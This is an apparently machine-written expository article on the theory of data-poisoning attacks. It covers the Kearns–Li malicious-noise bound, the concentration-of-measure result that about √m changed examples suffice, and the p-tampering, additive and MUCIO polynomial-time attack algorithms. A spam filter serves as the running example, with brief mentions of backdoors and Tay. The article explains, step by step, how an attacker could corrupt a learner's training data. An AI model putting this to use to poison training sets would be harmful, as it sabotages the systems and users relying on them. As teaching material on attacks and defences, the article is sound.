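# Provable data-poisoning attacks: polynomial running time and practical feasibility

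## Poisoning attacks, attackers' powers, and what counts as a proof

A data-poisoning attack changes part of the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the system fails in a way the attacker chose. An evasion attack leaves the training alone and disguises an input to fool a system already in use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), lists cases of poisoning outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned language from its users and picked up offensive statements. A group of extremists submitted pictures of wheeled portable ovens under an antisemitic label to corrupt Google's image search.

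Researchers have studied poisoning attacks in theory as well as in experiments. Since 2017, theorists have proved that an attacker who changes a small part of the training data can make a failure almost certain, provided the failure already had a modest chance of happening. They have also proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the changes. The proofs cover every deterministic training procedure. Whether an attacker could do this to a large model depends on how the proofs define their terms.

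### A spam filter as the running example

An organisation keeps m past emails, each labelled "spam" or "legitimate". These m labelled emails are the training set. A training procedure, called the learner, takes the training set and returns a trained model, which here is the filter that will sort future emails. Theorists treat the learner as a function. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) define it as a deterministic mapping from a sample of labelled examples to a prediction rule, so the same labelled emails always give the same filter. A training run is one complete execution of the learner on one training set.

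SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, works this way. It gives each word a raw score, which is the share of spam emails that contain the word divided by the sum of that share and the corresponding share for legitimate emails. Suppose "tender" appears in 20 of 5,000 spam emails (0.4%) and 100 of 5,000 legitimate ones (2%). Its score is 0.4 / (0.4 + 2), or about 0.17, which is some evidence that an email containing it is legitimate. A rival firm then sends 101 junk emails that contain "tender", and the organisation correctly files them as spam. The score rises to about 0.54 at the next training run. Genuine messages about tenders now look more like spam, even though the rival didn't break into any system or mislabel any emails.

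In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned a spam filter with emails that each contained a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words. After they added 101 of these emails to a training set of 10,000, the filter marked legitimate mail as "spam" or "unsure" so often that they judged most users would gain nothing from keeping it on. The attack emails were only about 1% of the training set by number, but they made up a much larger share of its text. With 204 of them, the attack text was about seven times as long as all the original emails together.

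### What an attacker may do, know and want

The rival in the example can only add training examples. Someone with access to the organisation's archive could replace old emails with new ones, or flip labels without changing the text. The attacker's budget is the number of examples they add or change. For a given budget, adding examples is much easier in practice than replacing or relabelling them, because anyone can send an email but few people can alter an archive.

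A clean-label attack further requires every example the attacker supplies to carry its correct label, as the junk emails did. This restriction weakens the attacker, so a proof that the attacker succeeds is a stronger result. A defender who had experts check every label would find nothing to correct. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018), which contains the central theorem on efficient poisoning, uses a clean-label attacker who also works online, deciding what to do with each training example as it arrives, without knowing the ones still to come.

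Attackers also differ in what they know. In a second attack by Nelson and colleagues, the attacker targeted one legitimate email and had to guess its words. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, though this figure is rough because there were only 20 targets. The standard terms for attackers' knowledge come from the US standards institute, NIST (2025). White-box attackers know the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, while black-box attackers know next to nothing and can at most send inputs to the trained model. There are many levels of knowledge in between.

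The dictionary attack aimed to reduce the filter's overall accuracy. The attack on a single email aimed to cause an error on one chosen input, and it is harder to notice because it could leave the filter's other decisions mostly unchanged. A third goal is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only on inputs meeting a condition the attacker has chosen. For example, a spammer might arrange for any email containing a certain odd phrase to pass as legitimate. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker must be able to influence the inputs at the time of use as well as the training data, because somebody has to put the phrase into the email.

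The theory treats all of these as bad events. A bad event is any yes-or-no property of the trained model that the attacker wants to be true, such as "the filter blocks this email" or "the filter errs on more than 5% of mail". Because the training emails are drawn at random from all the emails that might have come, a bad event has some probability ε of happening even without tampering. The theorems concern how far an attacker can raise this probability above ε.

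### Polynomial time and oracle access

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a constant times a fixed power of its input size. Both the constant and the power can be arbitrarily large. In learning theory, an algorithm is usually called "efficient" if it runs in time polynomial in quantities such as the number of features and the inverse of the permitted error (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*).

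Calling polynomial-time algorithms efficient is a useful convention, but some of them take too long to run in practice. Suppose m = 10,000 and a computer performs a billion steps a second. A polynomial-time algorithm that needs m² steps performs 10⁸ of them and finishes in a tenth of a second. Another that needs m¹⁰ steps performs 10⁴⁰ and finishes in about 3 × 10²³ years, some twenty trillion times the age of the universe. On small inputs, an exponential algorithm can even be faster than a polynomial one. An algorithm that takes 2ᵐ steps is faster than one that takes m¹⁰ for every m from 2 to 58. The distinction between polynomial and exponential time describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't settle whether an attack is feasible on an input of a particular size.

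The definition of a step matters as much as the exponent. Many algorithms rely on oracle access, meaning they can run some procedure on inputs of their choice and see the output, but can't look inside it. Theorists usually count each oracle query as one step, however long the answer takes to compute. If the procedure is a learner and each training run takes a second, 10⁸ such steps take more than three years.

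Mahloujifar and Mahmoody call their attack black-box, but their attacker has much more access than the black-box attacker of the NIST taxonomy, who knows almost nothing. Their theorem gives the attacker oracle access to the learner itself, so the attacker can repeatedly submit an entire training set and get back the filter that would result. An outsider can often use a public service to submit an email to a finished filter and see the verdict, but oracle access to the learner amounts to owning a copy of the victim's training procedure and the machines to run it.

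### A harmful training set, a way to find it, and the means to use it

Suppose an attacker may replace 100 of the organisation's 10,000 emails and wants the filter to block one particular message. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose which 100 emails to replace, even before counting the possible contents of the replacements. An existence result, also called an "information-theoretic" result, is a proof that at least one of these possible training sets produces the bad event. A reader could reasonably dismiss it because it gives no practical way to find that set.

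Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that, for deterministic learners, a polynomial-time attacker can find training data replacements that cause a bad event, provided the event is easy to check and already has a constant probability of happening without an attack. This is a much stronger claim than that such replacements exist. Much of cryptography relies on problems whose solutions exist but which nobody can find in reasonable time. The result rules out any general defence against poisoning that relies only on the search taking more than polynomial time.

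An attack that provably runs in polynomial time may still be too expensive or difficult to carry out. The attacker needs enough training runs, a supply of realistic examples, and a way to replace the original emails in the training set with the chosen ones. Experiments can test whether an attack is practical against a particular system. The attack on SpamBayes cost about as much as sending 101 long emails, and attacks on language models have also been cheap in some settings.

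Proving one of these claims does not prove the next. An attack on SpamBayes that takes little computation proves nothing about other learners, whose arithmetic may be quite different. A theorem about all deterministic learners can be correct without providing a computationally feasible attack on any large one. The claim that poisoning is "provably" possible can therefore mean different things, depending on which of these results was proved and for which learners.

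### Valiant's malicious noise and the Kearns–Li bound

The theory began as a study of errors in data. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed what is now the standard mathematical model of learning from examples, in which a learner must, with high probability, return a rule whose error rate is below some target e, whatever distribution the examples come from. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) extended some of his algorithms to tolerate a certain rate of errors in the examples. In its model of malicious noise, each example the learner requests is, independently, honest with probability 1 − η and chosen by an adversary with probability η. The adversary can supply any example with any label. It knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power.

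Valiant suspected that learning might be "only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li proved this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988. They showed that no learner can guarantee error below e once the noise rate η reaches e/(1 + e), however much data or computing time it has. The proof requires only that the candidate rules include some that agree on certain inputs and disagree on others, which is true of practically any interesting collection.

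The proof is short, especially in Diochnos's version. Suppose every message is one of two emails, u with probability 1 − e or v with probability e. There are two candidate rules, which both call u legitimate, but one calls v spam and the other calls it legitimate. A filter that mislabels v has error e, which is too high, so the learner must determine v's true label. With probability η, the adversary gets to choose the example, and it always sends v with the wrong label. Correctly labeled copies of v then arrive at rate (1 − η)e and mislabeled copies at rate η. These rates are equal when η = e/(1 + e), and the examples then have the same distribution whichever rule is true.

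For a target error of 10%, the critical noise rate is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Suppose the adversary controls 100 of 1,100 examples, and the 1,000 honest ones are 900 copies of u and 100 of v. The adversary adds 100 copies of v with the wrong label, so the learner receives 900 copies of u, 100 of v marked spam and 100 of v marked legitimate. Both rules fit these examples equally well, and more data would not help because the proportions would stay the same. Kearns and Li summarise the result as meaning that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error in the data.

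The constant depends on what kind of filter the learner may return. If the filter tosses a fair coin each time v arrives, it is wrong on v half the time under either rule, and its error is 5% instead of 10%. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that, in general, the best achievable error under malicious noise is about η/(1 − η) for deterministic rules and half that for randomised ones. This explains why the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the critical rate as 2e/(1 + 2e), or about 16.7% for the same 10% target. Blanc also notes that the lower bound for deterministic rules relies on a single input that appears repeatedly in the data, as v does, but few real inboxes contain such a message.

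The Kearns–Li bound, which some later authors treat as a poisoning theorem, concerns a distribution built to make learning hard. It does not show how to attack a given filter on given mail. The adversary in the proof needs very little computation, since it only repeats one email with a false label, but a clean-label attacker cannot use false labels. Diochnos distinguishes noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may change, from poisoning, where the adversary chooses them within a budget. Choosing the examples helps the adversary even against the best possible learner. In the "nasty noise" model, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the whole clean training set before choosing which fraction η to corrupt. The best error for deterministic rules then rises from about η/(1 − η) to about 2η.

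Overall error is a poor guide to what an attacker can do to one email that matters. If an attacker corrupts 100 emails out of 10,000, a well-chosen learner with enough data can still hold its overall error to around 2%. But against a given deterministic filter that already had some chance of blocking the targeted email, changing on the order of √m of the m emails (100 when m is 10,000) can make the block nearly certain.

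## Why changing about √m training examples is enough

The √m figure comes from a general fact about large collections of independent random choices. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) observed that a training set is such a collection, and used this to prove that a small set of harmful changes exists for nearly every training set, whichever deterministic learner the victim uses.

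### Training as a yes-or-no function

The training set is a list z₁, …, zₘ of independently drawn emails, each with its correct label. Let f(z₁, …, zₘ) equal 1 if the model trained on this list has the property the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The learner is deterministic, so the list alone determines f.

The function f includes every detail of the learner, from its architecture to its settings. The proof assumes only that f equals 1 with probability ε when nobody tampers with the training examples, so the theorem covers both a word-counting filter and a neural network. For the same reason, it can't make use of any weakness specific to either.

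A training set is bad if f equals 1 on it. The Hamming distance between two training sets is the number of positions in which they differ, so an attacker who can change up to b examples can reach exactly the training sets within distance b of the original. The attack can succeed whenever one of these is bad, so we need to know how many training sets lie within distance b of a bad one.

### Concentration of measure

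Almost all of them do, even for quite small b. In a space of many independent coordinates, almost every point lies near any set that is not too small, a fact known as concentration of measure. It began as a consequence of classical results about high-dimensional spheres, and Vitali Milman popularised it as a subject of its own in the 1970s, according to Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*. The version that matters for poisoning is an inequality from Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*. Applied to training sets, it reads:

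Pr[distance to the nearest bad training set ≥ k] ≤ exp(−k²/m) / ε

Here exp(x) means 2.718… raised to the power x. The attacker wants the probability on the left to be at most δ, the chance of failure they are willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for k gives the budget:

k = √(m · ln(1/(εδ)))

Suppose m = 10,000 and the filter has a 0.1% chance of blocking a particular legitimate message. To raise that chance to 99%, the attacker needs at most about 340 changes, or 3.4% of the emails. With a million emails, the same jump takes about 3,400 changes, which is a larger number but only 0.34% of the data. Rarity gives the defender little protection, because ε appears only inside a logarithm. If the chance of a wrongful block were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the budget for 10,000 emails would rise from 340 to about 430. (Some learners have an ε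 so small that even the logarithm is large, and they do resist small numbers of changes.)

The 2018 theorem was much stronger than earlier results. Two of the same three researchers had shown in 2017 that an attacker who can alter a random fraction p of the examples can raise the failure probability by an amount on the order of p. Altering 3.4% of the data would then raise it by a few percentage points. But the earlier attacker worked online, choosing each change without seeing later examples, whereas the attacker in the 2018 theorem reads the entire training set before choosing what to change.

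Having to use correct labels does not make this attack harder. Every training set in the space contains only correctly labelled emails, so even the bad ones could have arrived without tampering, and the attacker takes the replacement emails from those bad sets.

### Why the inequality holds

A short argument gives nearly the same budget. Let D be the distance from a random training set to the nearest bad one. Replacing a single email changes D by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, any function of m independent inputs with this property falls b or more below its average with probability at most exp(−2b²/m). Large drops are unlikely because the effects of independent inputs mostly cancel.

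D equals zero exactly when the training set is already bad, which happens with probability ε. If the average of D is a, then D falls a below its average with probability ε, so ε ≤ exp(−2a²/m), which rearranges to a ≤ √(m · ln(1/ε)/2). The average must be small because D is rarely far from it and yet is sometimes zero. For 10,000 emails and an ε of 0.1%, the average distance is at most 186.

McDiarmid's inequality limits upward deviations in the same way, so with probability at least 99%, D exceeds its average by less than 152. Adding 186 and 152 gives 338, slightly less than the 340 from the simpler formula. Talagrand reaches the same sum by induction, adding one coordinate at a time.

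Mahloujifar and colleagues consider an attacker with no fixed cap on the number of changes, who makes as many as the given training set requires. This attacker always succeeds and makes at most 186 changes on average.

### Ten thousand fair bits

To see the geometry, suppose each of the 10,000 training emails is spam or legitimate with equal probability, and write 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate. Consider a very crude learner that ignores the text and returns a filter that blocks the target message if at least 5,155 of the emails are spam.

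The number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. The threshold of 5,155 is 3.1 standard deviations above the average, so the bad event happens about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who flips a 0 to a 1 replaces a legitimate email with a correctly labeled spam email.

A training set with exactly 5,000 ones needs 155 flips to reach the threshold of 5,155. Some training sets have fewer ones and need more flips, but about 99% have at least 4,884. For those, 271 flips are enough to bring about the bad event (4,884 + 271 = 5,155).

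A set containing only one training set in a thousand can lie within 271 changes of nearly all the others because the count of ones hardly varies. The count could be anything from 0 to 10,000, yet the top 0.1% of training sets and the bottom 1% are only 5.4 standard deviations apart, or 271 ones. By comparison, two training sets drawn at random differ in about 5,000 positions.

### Why the order √m cannot be improved

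The same crude learner shows that no theorem about all learners can guarantee an attack that needs far fewer changes. Each change moves the count by one. For any m, a threshold that random data crosses 0.1% of the time lies about 1.55√m above the average, so about half of all training sets need at least that many changes. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) describes the whole bound, including its logarithm, as optimal up to a constant factor.

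Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) worked out the exact worst case for fair bits in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. They considered an attacker who alters the bits of an input to a finished model, but the same mathematics applies to training sets. They used a 1960s theorem by Harper and Nigmatullin, which shows that among all sets of a given probability, those that consist of every string with a count beyond some threshold have the fewest near neighbours. Threshold events are therefore the hardest to reach, and 271 flips are enough to reach *any* bad event of probability 0.1% on 10,000 fair bits. Talagrand remarks that fair bits are intuitively the worst case among all kinds of independent coordinates, so part of the gap between 271 and 340 probably comes from the method of proof.

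Many bad events take far fewer changes to cause. Suppose a learner produces a filter that blocks the target message if the first ten training emails are all spam. This also happens about 0.1% of the time (once in 1,024), but ten changes always suffice, even if m is a billion. The theorem gives a number of changes that works against even the hardest learner to attack with a given ε. A real learner may require far fewer, but finding out how many requires examining that learner.

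### A worse model, or one wrong answer

Mahloujifar and colleagues state their theorem for two kinds of bad event. One concerns the learner's confidence, the probability that it returns a model with error below some target. Suppose a learner trained on 10,000 clean emails produces a filter with at most 5% error 99.9% of the time. An attacker who changes 340 of those emails can cut that probability to 1%.

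The theorem gives no information about how far the filter's error rises above 5%, and an error of 5.1% already counts as a failure. An attacker who wanted a useless filter would have to choose a bad event such as "the error exceeds 40%". For a good learner, that event is so unlikely that the formula's budget can become a sizeable share of the training set. The theorem is therefore consistent with the existence of algorithms that provably learn well from partly corrupted data. As Etesami and colleagues point out, those algorithms limit the size of the error, while the attack raises the probability of a yes-or-no property.

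The other kind of bad event is an error on one chosen input. The filter either blocks the message or lets it through, so a near miss is impossible. The attacker has to know the message in advance, but the theorem then raises the probability of a wrongful block from ε to at least 1 − δ with the same budget as before. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider this the more devastating result, because the usual guarantees in learning theory reduce the error only to about 1/m. If ε is 1/m and m is 10,000, about 372 changes (3.7% of the data) raise the probability of a block to 99%. With a million emails and an ε of one in a million, it takes about 4,300 changes, or 0.43% of the data. So a defender who collects more data and trains a correspondingly better filter forces the attacker to change more emails, but a smaller share of them.

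### Why random search fails

If a bad training set lies within the budget, the attacker in the proof switches to any such set, and otherwise changes nothing. The theorem is an existence result, so it gives no method for finding a bad training set. The proof only measures how much of the space lies near one, much as one can prove that two people in a large crowd share a birthday without learning who they are.

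Making random changes and retraining until the bad event happens is hopeless in the fair-bit example. Suppose the attacker starts from a training set with 5,000 ones and flips 271 bits at random. About half the flips turn a 0 into a 1 and the rest do the opposite, so the number of ones typically changes by about 16. The attacker needs it to rise by 155, which requires at least 213 of the 271 flips to land on zeros. The chance of that is less than one in 10²². At a billion attempts a second, success would take some 400,000 years on average, and for a real learner each attempt requires a training run. With a million bits and the number of flips scaled to match, the chance drops below one in 10²⁰⁰.

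Making more random changes doesn't help an attacker who stays anywhere near the budget. Redrawing every email from scratch would produce the bad event 0.1% of the time, but it would change about 5,000 of the bits.

An attacker who knew this learner's rule would replace legitimate emails with spam until the count reached 5,155, rather than search at random. Etesami and colleagues therefore studied a version in which the attacker can't tell which changes help. For each position in the training set, a hidden coin toss decides whether a 1 counts towards the bad event or against it. Without an attack, the bad event happens about half the time. Suppose the attacker prepares a list of guesses in advance, each differing from the original training set in at most, say, m^0.9 positions. Etesami and colleagues proved that no list of polynomial length can raise the probability of success to any fixed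 level above one half.

Using the result of each training run to choose the next guess doesn't help an attacker who tests only training sets within the budget. The search ends at the first "yes", so every test before the last one returns "no". The attacker can therefore write down the whole sequence of guesses beforehand as a fixed list.

The problem is hard partly because f outputs only yes or no. If a filter reported a spam score, the attacker could see whether each change had helped and approach the threshold one email at a time. The theorem covers bad events without such a score, for which an efficient search has to train on data sets that differ from the original in more positions than the attacker may change in the end. Etesami and colleagues found this surprising, since the attacker can use these data sets only as a source of information. The polynomial-time attack of Mahloujifar and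 Mahmoody gets this information by randomly redrawing the examples that have yet to arrive.

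## The polynomial-time attack, step by step

The first provable polynomial-time poisoning attacks slightly predate the √m theorem. They work against every deterministic learner but have to change a constant fraction of the training set. Two later algorithms, from 2018 and 2019, need only about √m changes, mostly because the attacker can choose which examples to change.

### Attacks in which chance picks the examples

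The older attacks use a model called p-tampering. Training examples arrive one at a time, and each independently has a probability p of being open to tampering. The attacker can replace an open example with any other correctly labelled one, but can't change the rest. The idea comes from cryptography, where Austrin, Chung and colleagues showed in *On the Impossibility of Cryptography with Tamperable Randomness* that tampering in this way with the random bits honest parties use in their protocols undermines any encryption scheme. In 2017 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody applied the idea to learners, with the attacker aiming to cause an error on one chosen input.

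For a yes-or-no bad event, their attack raises the probability from ε to

ε / (1 − p(1 − ε))

In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody achieved the corresponding gain in polynomial time for graded outcomes as well, such as the average loss of a randomised learner.

These gains are small. Suppose a filter has a 50% chance of blocking the target message. If 1% of the emails are open to tampering, the attack raises that chance to 50.25%. The attacker must be able to tamper with a third of the emails to raise it to 60%, and with about 99% of them to raise it to 99%.

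More computing power would not help the attacker much. Suppose the filter blocks the target message unless the training set contains an email from one particular supplier, who writes so rarely that a training set contains 0.69 of their emails on average and half of all training sets contain none. An attacker who could choose which emails to replace would replace the supplier's and succeed every time. A p-tampering attacker with p = 1% has only a 1% chance of being able to replace each one, so the best possible strategy raises the probability of a block from 50% to 50.35%. Mahloujifar and colleagues report more generally that, for some bad events and small p, no p-tampering attacker gains more than about p·ε·ln(1/ε).

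They also studied a weaker attacker, who can only keep an open example or swap it for a fresh random one. With a third of the emails open, this attacker raises a 50% chance to 57% instead of 60%. But the attack needs few spare emails, since a pool of about (1 + p)·m examples is enough. Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman had earlier considered the same kind of tampering by someone who controls a share p of Bitcoin's computing power and wants to bias random numbers drawn from its blockchain.

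p-tampering is also too weak to stop a learner from learning. When some candidate rule fits all the data, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that learning remains possible for any constant p below 1. Every example still carries a correct label, and a fraction 1 − p of them are untouched, so a learner with enough data can rely on those. They then considered an attacker who picks which examples to change, up to a fraction p. If the attacker has to pick before seeing each example, learning is still possible. If the attacker can look first, it sometimes is not, because the attacker can remove the very examples that would tell two rules apart. The ability to look first is also essential to the √m attacks.

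### Partial expectations

An attacker with a limited budget needs to know how much each arriving email matters. The partial expectation, q, measures this. It is the probability of the bad event when the first i emails are fixed and the rest are still random. Before any email arrives, q equals ε. After the last one, nothing is random, so q is 1 if the bad event has happened and 0 otherwise.

In a simple example, a filter blocks the target message if at least two of its three training emails are spam, and each email is equally likely to be spam or legitimate. At the start, the probability q that the filter blocks the target is 1/2. If the first email is spam, q rises to 3/4, the probability that at least one of the other two is spam. If the second is legitimate, q falls back to 1/2. The third email then moves q to 1 if it is spam or to 0 if it is legitimate.

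Without interference, the average value of q over all possible next emails equals its current value. At least one possible next email must therefore keep q the same or raise it, so an attacker who replaces an email with the one that gives the highest q never lowers q.

The attacker can't calculate q exactly for a complicated learner, but can estimate it with oracle access. They keep the first i emails, draw the rest afresh, train a filter and check whether the bad event happens. They repeat this many times and use the fraction of runs in which the bad event happens as the estimate of q. The p-tampering attacks already used these estimates. Whenever an email was open to tampering, the attacker drew random candidates and was more likely to accept those that gave a higher q.

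### The additive attack

In their 2018 attack, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody fix a small threshold λ and apply the following rule to each arriving email.

1. If some possible email would raise q by at least λ, use the best such email, whatever has actually arrived.
2. If no email would do that, but the one that has arrived would lower q by at least λ, replace it with the email that gives the highest q.
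3. Otherwise, keep the email that has arrived.

The supplier example shows why the attacker needs to look at the arriving email. An ordinary email raises q only slightly, by ruling out one more chance for the supplier to appear, so the attacker never finds a large gain. An email from the supplier would reduce q to zero, so the attacker replaces it on seeing it.

The proof also depends on the threshold in step 2. The formal algorithm includes it, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody leave it out of their informal summary, where the attacker replaces any email that lowers q at all. If the outcome depended on whether the sum of ten thousand fair bits reached a cutoff, that attacker would replace nearly every 0 until the outcome was settled.

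To see why the attack works, consider how it could fail. q starts at ε and would have to end at zero. Replacements never lower q, so the emails that the attacker keeps would have to bring it down by at least ε in total. Each kept email moves q by less than λ, and on average these moves are not downward, because the attacker has removed only the large falls. Azuma's inequality, a relative of McDiarmid's for steps that may depend on earlier ones, limits how far such a sequence can sink. It gives

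Pr[failure] ≤ exp(−ε² / (2mλ²))

The steps partly cancel, so m of them typically add up to no more than about λ√m. If λ is a small enough multiple of 1/√m, the kept emails will rarely reduce the starting value ε to zero. For m = 10,000, ε = 50% and a failure probability δ of 1%, λ has to be about 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points.

The average number of changes also has a limit. Without interference, q would on average stay level from one email to the next. Each replacement improves on this by at least λ, either by raising q or by preventing a fall. Since q can't exceed 1, the total average improvement is at most 1 − ε, so the attacker makes at most (1 − ε)/λ changes on average, or about 303 in the example. Etesami and colleagues give m/λ instead of 1/λ when they summarise this argument, but m/λ is larger than the training set, so it can't be what they meant.

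These calculations assume that the attacker knows q exactly. The full proof leaves room for errors in the estimates and arrives at a larger average budget:

(2/ε) · √(m · ln(2/δ))

For the same example this is about 921 changes, or 9.2% of the emails. With a million emails it is about 9,200, or 0.92%.

The weakness of the attack is the factor 1/ε, since the existence theorem has ε only inside a logarithm. Here, an event that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many changes. With 10,000 emails and δ = 1%, the bound exceeds the whole training set once ε falls below 4.6%. For large m, the formal theorems guarantee that the changes are a vanishing share of the data if ε shrinks more slowly than log m/√m. To keep the number near √m, up to logarithmic factors, ε may shrink no faster than one over a fixed power of log m. (A remark elsewhere in the same paper has the direction of these conditions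 reversed.)

This leaves out the cases a careful defender would care about most. For 10,000 emails and an ε of 0.1%, about 340 changes are enough in principle, but the additive attack gives no useful way to find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody left open whether any polynomial-time attack could do so.

### Measuring changes as ratios

The following year Etesami and colleagues answered that question with an algorithm called MUCIO, short for "MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer". It follows the same three steps but judges each email by the ratio in which it changes q:

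1. If some possible email would multiply q by e^λ or more, use the best such email.
2. If no email would do that, but the arriving one would multiply q by e^(−λ) or less, replace it with the best email.
3. Otherwise, keep the arriving email.

For small λ, these tests check whether an email changes q by about a fraction λ of its current value. With λ = 0.037, the attacker takes any chance to raise q from 0.1% to 0.104%, but needs a gain of about 1.9 percentage points when q is 50%. An additive attack has to use one threshold throughout, and that threshold has to be tiny if ε is small. With ε = 0.1%, the formal version would use a λ of about two in a million, so it would use up changes on gains of that size even after q had reached 50%.

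Using ratios also removes the risk of failure, as long as the attacker knows q exactly. A kept email can lower q by only a few per cent of its value, and a replacement never lowers it, so q never reaches zero. Since q has to end at either 0 or 1, it ends at 1, and the attack always succeeds. An additive attack with too large a threshold could fail at the first email. If q is 0.1% and λ is 1%, a fall to zero is too small to trigger a replacement.

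To count the replacements, Etesami and colleagues track ln(1/q), which starts at ln(1/ε) and ends at ln(1) = 0. Each replacement either lowers it by at least λ or prevents a rise of at least λ.

The emails that the attacker keeps push slightly the other way. Suppose q is equally likely to rise by 3% or fall by 3%. Its average stays the same, but ln(1.03) is about 0.0296 and ln(0.97) is about −0.0305, so the average of ln(q) falls by about 0.00045. This is 0.03²/2. In general, ln(1/q) drifts up by at most λ²/2 per email, or mλ²/2 over the whole training set. The replacements have to make up for this drift as well as the starting distance, but no more than that:

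λ · E[changes] − mλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε)

Here E[changes] is the average number of changes. Dividing by λ gives

E[changes] ≤ ln(1/ε)/λ + mλ/2

A larger λ makes each replacement count for more but allows more drift. The best compromise is λ = √(2·ln(1/ε)/m), which makes the two terms equal and gives an average budget of

√(2m · ln(1/ε))

With 10,000 emails and an ε of 0.1%, the optimal λ is 0.037. About 186 changes raise q from 0.1% to 1, and another 186 cancel the drift, for a total of 372.

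### The attack on ten thousand fair bits

One example is the crude learner that blocks the target message if at least 5,155 of 10,000 emails are spam. The attacker does not know this rule and sees only the outcomes of training runs. With the optimal λ, the attacker intervenes if some email would raise q by at least 3.8% of its value, or if the arriving email would lower q by at least 3.6%.

At the start, a spam email raises q by 3.4% and a legitimate one lowers it by the same proportion. Neither change is large enough for the attacker to intervene, so it keeps either kind of email. Suppose that 500 of the first 1,000 emails are spam. The spam count still has to end 155 above average, but only 9,000 emails are left, so each one affects q more. A legitimate email would now lower q by 3.7%, which is enough for the attacker to replace it with spam.

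If a lucky run of spam puts the count ahead, each email matters less and the attacker goes back to waiting. The attacker therefore makes changes across much of the training set, at points where the count has fallen behind. The attacker needs only the estimates of q to tell which changes help.

The bound of 372 applies to any learner with the same ε, and many attacks need far fewer changes. In the supplier example, the bound for ε = 50% is 118, but the attacker replaces only the supplier's emails, 0.69 of them on average. The count in the proof is also slightly too high because it includes every time the attacker chooses the best email, even when the one that arrived was already as good and didn't need replacing.

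### How the budgets compare

The table gives the average number of changes that each argument guarantees is enough when m = 10,000. The additive figures allow a 1% chance of failure. The last column gives the bound from McDiarmid's inequality on the average distance to the nearest bad training set. An attacker could achieve this bound only by seeing the whole training set and having unlimited computing power.

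| Chance without attack (ε) | Additive attack (2018) | MUCIO (2019) | Existence argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 921 | 118 | 59 |
| 10% | about 4,600 | 215 | 107 |
| 0.1% | about 460,000 | 372 | 186 |

The additive figure in the last row is 46 times the size of the training set, so it gives the attacker no information. An attacker with a budget of 10,000 changes could replace the whole set. MUCIO needs 372 changes, and for a training set of a million emails it would need about 3,700, or 0.37% of the data.

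MUCIO's guarantee is exactly twice the existence bound in every row, because √(2m·ln(1/ε)) is twice √(m·ln(1/ε)/2). The guaranteed average is therefore at most twice as large for an attacker who handles the emails in order without seeing later ones, although the actual numbers for a given learner may differ by more or less than a factor of two.

Knowing the average number of changes may not be enough for an attacker with a strict limit, such as someone who can get only 400 emails into the archive. Etesami and colleagues also bound the probability that the attack needs k or more changes. If q is known exactly, this probability is at most exp(mλ² − kλ)/ε. Setting λ = k/(2m) and allowing a 1% chance that the attack runs out of changes gives a cap of 2·√(m·ln(1/(0.01·ε))). For 10,000 emails and an ε of 0.1%, the cap is about 679, again twice the 340 of the existence theorem.

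The parameters at the end of the proof give a larger cap, about 1,008 in this example, because they multiply log(1/ε) by log(1/δ). The theorem instead uses log(1/(εδ)), which is the sum of those two logarithms. The smaller cap follows from the inequality in the proof and agrees with the theorem.

The same paper covers the case where some emails are harder to replace than others. Each position in the training set may have its own cost, and the gain the attacker requires before changing an email is proportional to that cost. If the squares of the costs average 1, the bound on the total cost equals the bound on the number of changes when every change costs 1.

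### Giving up when q becomes too small

The idealised attack uses the exact value of q, which a real attacker can only estimate. The additive attack works with estimates that are within a small fixed margin of q. MUCIO needs estimates whose error is small relative to q, and these become harder to obtain as q shrinks. If the bad event happens in one out of a million retrained filters, the attacker needs many millions of training runs to tell whether an email changes that rate by a few per cent.

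Etesami and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule. If q falls below ε·e^(−τ), for a suitable number τ, the attacker leaves all remaining emails unchanged. Stopping early is now the main way the attack can fail.

It seldom happens, because the attack itself holds q up. At the optimal λ, the total downward drift of ln(q) is at most mλ²/2, which equals ln(1/ε). The proof uses Azuma's inequality again to show that ln(q) is unlikely to fall much further than that. Setting

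τ = ln(1/ε) + √(4 · ln(2m/δ) · ln(1/ε))

keeps the probability of giving up to about δ/2, before a small allowance for errors in the estimates.

With this τ, the cut-off is never lower than ε³δ/(2m), so the attacker gives up before q becomes exponentially small. Each estimate therefore needs a number of repetitions at most polynomial in m, 1/ε and 1/δ, as the theorem states. The cut-off can still be very low in practice. For 10,000 emails, an ε of 0.1% and a δ of 1%, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the number of training runs grows accordingly.

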